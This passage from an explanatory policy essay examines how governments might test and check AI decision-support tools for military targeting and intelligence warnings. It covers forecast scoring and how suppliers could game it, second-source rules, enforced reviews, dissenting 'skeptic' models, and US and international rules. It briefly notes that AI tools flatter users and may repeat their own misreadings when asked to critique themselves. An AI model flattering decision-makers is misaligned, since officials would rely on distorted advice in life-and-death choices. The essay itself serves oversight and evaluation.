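| The garrison's fuel lasts the month | 80% | No | 0.64 |
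| The rival closes its airspace | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The rival recalls its ambassador | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 2.39, so the Brier score is 0.239, barely better than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. Three confident mistakes account for 2.26 of the total.

The forecasts also show that the tool can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and that its main fault is overconfidence, which staff can correct for. It gave the first eight events an average probability of 86%, but only five of them, or 63%, happened. If it had given all eight a probability of 60%, its score would have been 0.19.

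Ten forecasts are too few to be sure the tool is miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated tool would get at least three of those eight wrong about 8% of the time by bad luck. If the same pattern continued over 100 forecasts, luck would no longer be a believable explanation.

An intelligence service can keep this kind of record. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence official Alan Barnes published scores for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their main error was underconfidence, whereas the tool was overconfident. Directive 203 requires agencies to review their products regularly against its standards, which include accuracy, but it does not require a running score of forecasts against outcomes. One official whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed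 suggested using AI to estimate how accurate past judgements had been, which would make scoring less work.

Scores are easy to manipulate. If the tool's supplier added 90 forecasts that the sun would rise, each at 99%, the Brier score would improve from 0.239 to 0.024. The institution therefore has to choose the questions itself and write them before the outcome is known. It should also compare tools only on the same questions.

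Forecasts are harder to score when the government acts on them. If it reinforces a border after a warning and no attack comes, the warning will count as a mistake even if it prevented a war. Scoring works best for events that the government can't influence, or for intermediate facts, such as whether a rival had moved its missiles. A tool's record on these is only indirect evidence of how good its strategic advice is.

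### A second source, and an unanswered warning

Requiring two sources with separate data before acting would greatly reduce false alarms. Two independent warning tools would both give false alarms in only two or three of 1,000 weeks, compared with 49 for one tool. But the government would miss about four of every 20 real attack preparations instead of two, because both tools would have to detect them. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could also use up the time the software saves.

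The government could keep most of the benefit by requiring more sources for more serious responses. One alarm might be enough to disperse aircraft or telephone the rival, while anything that could start a war would require independent confirmation. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) brings together policy proposals from an Australian-funded research project, including a similar one by Benjamin Zala of Monash University. He would limit what governments use AI-assisted warnings for and prioritize tasks such as working out how to evade an attack.

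Software can also block a strike from going forward for approval until someone has answered its warnings. Under such a rule, the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before Minab would have had to write down, for each target, why the old information was good enough. Experiments outside the military give this idea some support. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, when a simulated AI gave intentionally wrong suggestions, people performed better with checklists and enforced pauses than with explanations, although they disliked the checklists and pauses.

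The number of warnings largely determines whether this is practical. Suppose each answer takes ten minutes and five reviewers share the work. The 59 flags from the improved target check in the earlier example would take them about two hours. A general warning on 500 old records would take nearly 17 hours, and the reviewers would soon start typing "checked" without looking at the records. Hospitals have had this problem for decades. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. A block should therefore apply only to warnings that are serious and fairly often right, and somebody should count how many written answers turn out to be wrong.

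### Software that argues back

Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, is one of the more hopeful writers on AI in decisions about war. In *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* (2024), she argues that AI can strengthen leaders' memory, planning and ability to model other minds. She has since suggested using it to run alternative simulations that challenge a commander's biases. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a proposal for a "Chief Skeptic", an AI model built to dissent from the consensus. An official who favours reinforcing a border could ask such a tool for the best case against the plan and for the evidence that would show it to be wrong.

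Telling the tool in advance that the user wants disagreement takes little effort and counters sycophancy. It may also help groups, since in a randomised experiment outside the military, a language model that argued against an AI's recommendations seemed to help groups judge when to rely on them.

A tool that objects to every plan gives no evidence against any particular one, so its objections should not change anyone's estimate unless they contain a fact or an argument that staff can check. People also discount dissent that they know is an act. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter led groups to think more originally than someone playing devil's advocate did. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a unit to challenge its assessments, but Hamas still surprised the country in 2023.

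These tools will probably be most useful before officials have committed to a course of action. Directive 203 already requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have serious results. A language model could draft five explanations for a rival's troop movements in a minute and list the signs that would make each more or less likely, so analysts would know what to look for next. If possible, they should use a model from a different company than the one that gave the original advice, because a model asked to criticise its own advice may repeat the misreading behind it.

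### Measuring the whole staff

A good score for a tool doesn't show that a headquarters uses it well. Pfaff proposes three measures of "fit" for the tool and its users together, and illustrates them with an example in which armoured vehicles are spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suspect that the formation is a feint or protects something valuable, such as air defences, so they use the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support one explanation or the other.

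Representational fit concerns whether the system's picture of the battlefield has the right level of detail, makes unusual events stand out, and shows the limits of the system's knowledge. Pfaff suggests measuring the detection of unusual events with an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unusual events detected. A perfect score is 1. The warning tool described earlier has 18 correct alarms, 49 false alarms and two missed events in 1,000 weeks, so its F1 score is 2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 49 + 2), or 0.41.

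The F1 score has a weakness for this purpose because it weights a miss and a false alarm equally. At the more sensitive setting from the earlier examples, with 99% detection and 20% false alarms, the score would fall to 0.17. A government that could survive many false alarms but not one surprise attack might still prefer that setting, so it would do better to choose its own weights for the two errors.

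Staff assess inferential fit by listing the competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and scoring how well each accounts for the evidence, agrees with what they already know and helps the commander decide. Adaptive fit concerns what happens afterwards, including whether the staff and the software revise their assessments when new information arrives and examine other options. Pfaff recommends repeating all the scores in each planning cycle and watching the trend.

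Pfaff's proposed measures would catch problems that a Brier score misses, such as a staff that ignores good forecasts. But several of the scores depend on the judgement of the people being assessed, who could grow more confident in a wrong explanation and give it higher marks each week. Pfaff reports no trial of the measures. A headquarters could test them by having outsiders score the same exercise without knowing the staff's own marks.

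### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Software that suggests large numbers of targets therefore does not need the senior review that a missile choosing its own target may need.

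Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement, require operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage, preserve readable records of the AI's reasoning, and make legal reviews mandatory. Repeated reviews did not correct the record at Minab, so the review requirement should specify that reviewers check separate evidence. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicted in June that the Pentagon would soon update the directive, possibly with a radical change in approach. An update confined to weapons would still leave out decision-support tools.

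US intelligence agencies have a separate directive on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, but it leaves bias in analysis to Directive 203, whose standards predate today's language models. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, called for an update to make clear who is responsible for an analysis that AI helped write. Hughes and colleagues argue, reasonably, that in Britain the office issuing an assessment stays responsible for evaluating the AI used to produce it.

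Newer policies mainly encourage speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a 30-day deadline for adopting new models. That is enough time for some tests. For example, software can run a set of 1,000 stored questions in a day, and if the old model was wrong on 2% of them and the new one is wrong on 4%, staff will see about 40 errors instead of 20. But 30 days is too short to find out how officers' habits change when they use the new model, or whether its advice in a rare crisis is sound.

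National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, calls for both speed and reliability. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as putting fast adoption first, whereas the Biden administration's memorandum that it replaced put careful governance first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Crowell expects the pillars to become requirements in government contracts. Assurance could then have a practical effect, because a supplier can lose money by failing a contractual test, although the memorandum itself funded no testing.

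Congress has gone further on assessment. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to assess and oversee AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing before the framework is ready, because the armed forces are already using the tools.

In October the Pentagon also issued guidance on buying "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The 2025 executive order behind this policy defines truth-seeking partly as acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This requirement would be valuable for decision-support tools, and buyers could test whether tools meet it by asking them questions with no known answer. However, the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

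### What governments have agreed with each other

International rules have the same gap as Directive 3000.09. In November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. They have two years to draft a text and have not decided whether it will be binding. Decision support is part of a less advanced discussion of military AI as a whole, under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Those talks are informal and create no obligations, though governments could use them to compare how they test their tools.

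The United States and China also discussed AI in November, when President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

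These statements may help reassure each side that the other won't automate a decision to attack, but they would do little to improve the quality of advice. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is still involved in the decision, and so is a minister who mistakes one alarm on two screens for two alarms. Neither country can see how the other's officials use their tools, so a stronger promise would also be hard to check. Erskine's contributors recommend more modest steps, such as regularly discussing dangers and exchanging data on AI safety. They also suggest that close allies test how their systems interact, in both friendly and hostile roles.

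### Would an enemy exploit the delay?

The main objection to all these checks is that they take time, and an enemy that skips them will act first. Suppose a mobile missile launcher has a 5% chance of driving away in any given minute. A ten-minute check gives it a 40% chance of escaping, and it may then fire at a city or an air base. Hughes and colleagues add that an agency that does not use AI could miss patterns in its data and fail to warn of an attack. The January strategy likewise treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite behave as its makers intended.

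Pfaff replies that the advantage goes to the side that adapts faster, which is different from deciding faster. A staff that hits 100 wrong targets one hour sooner has wasted its weapons and may not find out for weeks. In Erskine's collection, Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen also argues for keeping some "slack", because a process with no spare time or staff works well until conditions change unexpectedly, and then nobody has room to improvise. He recommends virtual reality exercises that gradually speed up decisions to find the point at which people can no longer think about what they are approving. Armed forces could use the results to set a minimum time for each kind of decision.

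Delay also matters much more for some targets than for others. A school or a barracks will still be there after ten minutes, and most of the American targets in Iran were presumably chosen before aircraft took off. Checking these more carefully in the months before the war would have sacrificed little surprise. Some checks are quick even during a battle, because software can compare a building with a public map in seconds. It makes sense to send a pilot a warning first and check it afterwards, because a false alarm usually means only a detour.

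Some decisions are both urgent and impossible to reverse, such as how to respond to missiles that may be minutes away. No one can seek a second opinion or write a justification in that time. Governments have to do the checking beforehand, by testing the sensors separately, deciding which responses to allow after a single alarm, and protecting their forces well enough that they can wait before responding.
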